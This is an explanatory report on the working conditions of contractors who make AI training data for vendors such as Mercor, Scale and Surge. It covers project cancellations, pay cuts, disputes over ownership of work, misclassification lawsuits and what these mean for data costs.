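Katya's experience is common. Longreads (2026) excerpts a television writer's account of being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The Slack channel and shared documents would disappear. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. It also says that contractors choose when and how much to work. *I Work in Hollywood* contrasts that claim with a team leader's midnight message telling the writer not to rely on the work.

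A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria said her client cut the time allowed for each task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers also tripled. Her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, and she was not paid for time spent refreshing the page. In a Trustpilot review quoted by Fast Company, a worker reported losing $3,000 for completed work when a platform closed the account over alleged cheating. The worker denied cheating, and nobody has independently settled the dispute.

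In November 2025, Mercor ended the Instagram project and invited the same people to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. AI Productivity, a site openly critical of the company, reports that Mercor justified the new terms by citing steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. According to Dzieza, a supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue.

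Ownership of the work has also caused disagreement. Laura Kittel, an academic, read her Mercor contract as giving a client free use of her existing and future papers. When she asked to change it, Mercor's AI assistant replied that this wasn't possible. Mercor says the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use in a project.

The main legal question is whether these people are employees or independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Dzieza counted three class actions filed against Mercor within six months. The plaintiffs in all three argue that the company controls its workers too closely to treat them as contractors. Bianet reports that further suits followed in April 2026, after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. That month, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims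 over misclassification, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge faces similar claims about wages and employment status.

A Mercor spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The accounts of satisfied workers partly support her. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours for Mercor as in 40 hours of social work. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor, says his hourly rate matches his medical pay. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, takes projects in slow months and finds them rewarding. All three have another profession, while Katya and Chris needed the money to live.

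Some contractors report better experiences. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticizing AI-written articles and says the work has improved his own writing. One playwright told Dzieza he was making $10,000 a month. Reporters chose these examples, so they cannot show how many contractors are content.

The lawsuits could raise the cost of a demonstration. If an expert waits one unpaid hour for each task, and a court or a settlement makes the vendor pay for that hour, each accepted example would cost $486 instead of $347, with the other assumptions unchanged.
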